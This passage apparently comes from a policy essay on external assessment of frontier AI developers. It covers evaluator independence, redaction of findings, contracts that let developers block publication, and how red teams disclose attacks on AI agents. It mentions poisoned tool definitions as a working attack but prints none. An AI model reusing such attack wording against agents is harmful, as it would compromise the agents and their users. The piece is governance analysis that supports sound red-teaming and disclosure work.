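Evaluators can also lose their independence by staying too long. Charnock et al. want embedded teams to be present continuously because a developer's systems change quickly, but they acknowledge that evaluators may grow close to the people they assess. Replacing the team regularly would reduce this risk, but each new team would have to learn the systems from scratch, and few people are qualified. Charnock et al. suggest that the team's colleagues outside the developer could review the findings instead. These reviewers would be more detached but would know the systems only through the embedded team's account.

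The dispute over redaction is about who decides what the public can read. Charnock and colleagues would let developers remove sensitive details but not findings that are merely unflattering, and would have evaluators say whether the omissions affect their conclusions. Existing practice is looser. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which includes findings from the Anthropic pilot, omits some supporting context without marking each omission. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what developers disclose to the assessor and to the public.

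Some contracts might also let a developer block publication of the findings. More developers would probably agree to assessments on those terms, but the published reports would then come disproportionately from developers with good results.

Even an honest developer has reasons to withhold some details of an attack on an agent. The exact wording of a poisoned tool definition may be the best proof that an attack worked, and also the part that another attacker could most easily reuse. A red team could publish the type of flaw, the access it had, the number of attempts and whether the company had fixed the flaw. It could give the wording only to the company and any affected suppliers. Other researchers would then have to trust the team's result, unless the company let a second team repeat the attack.
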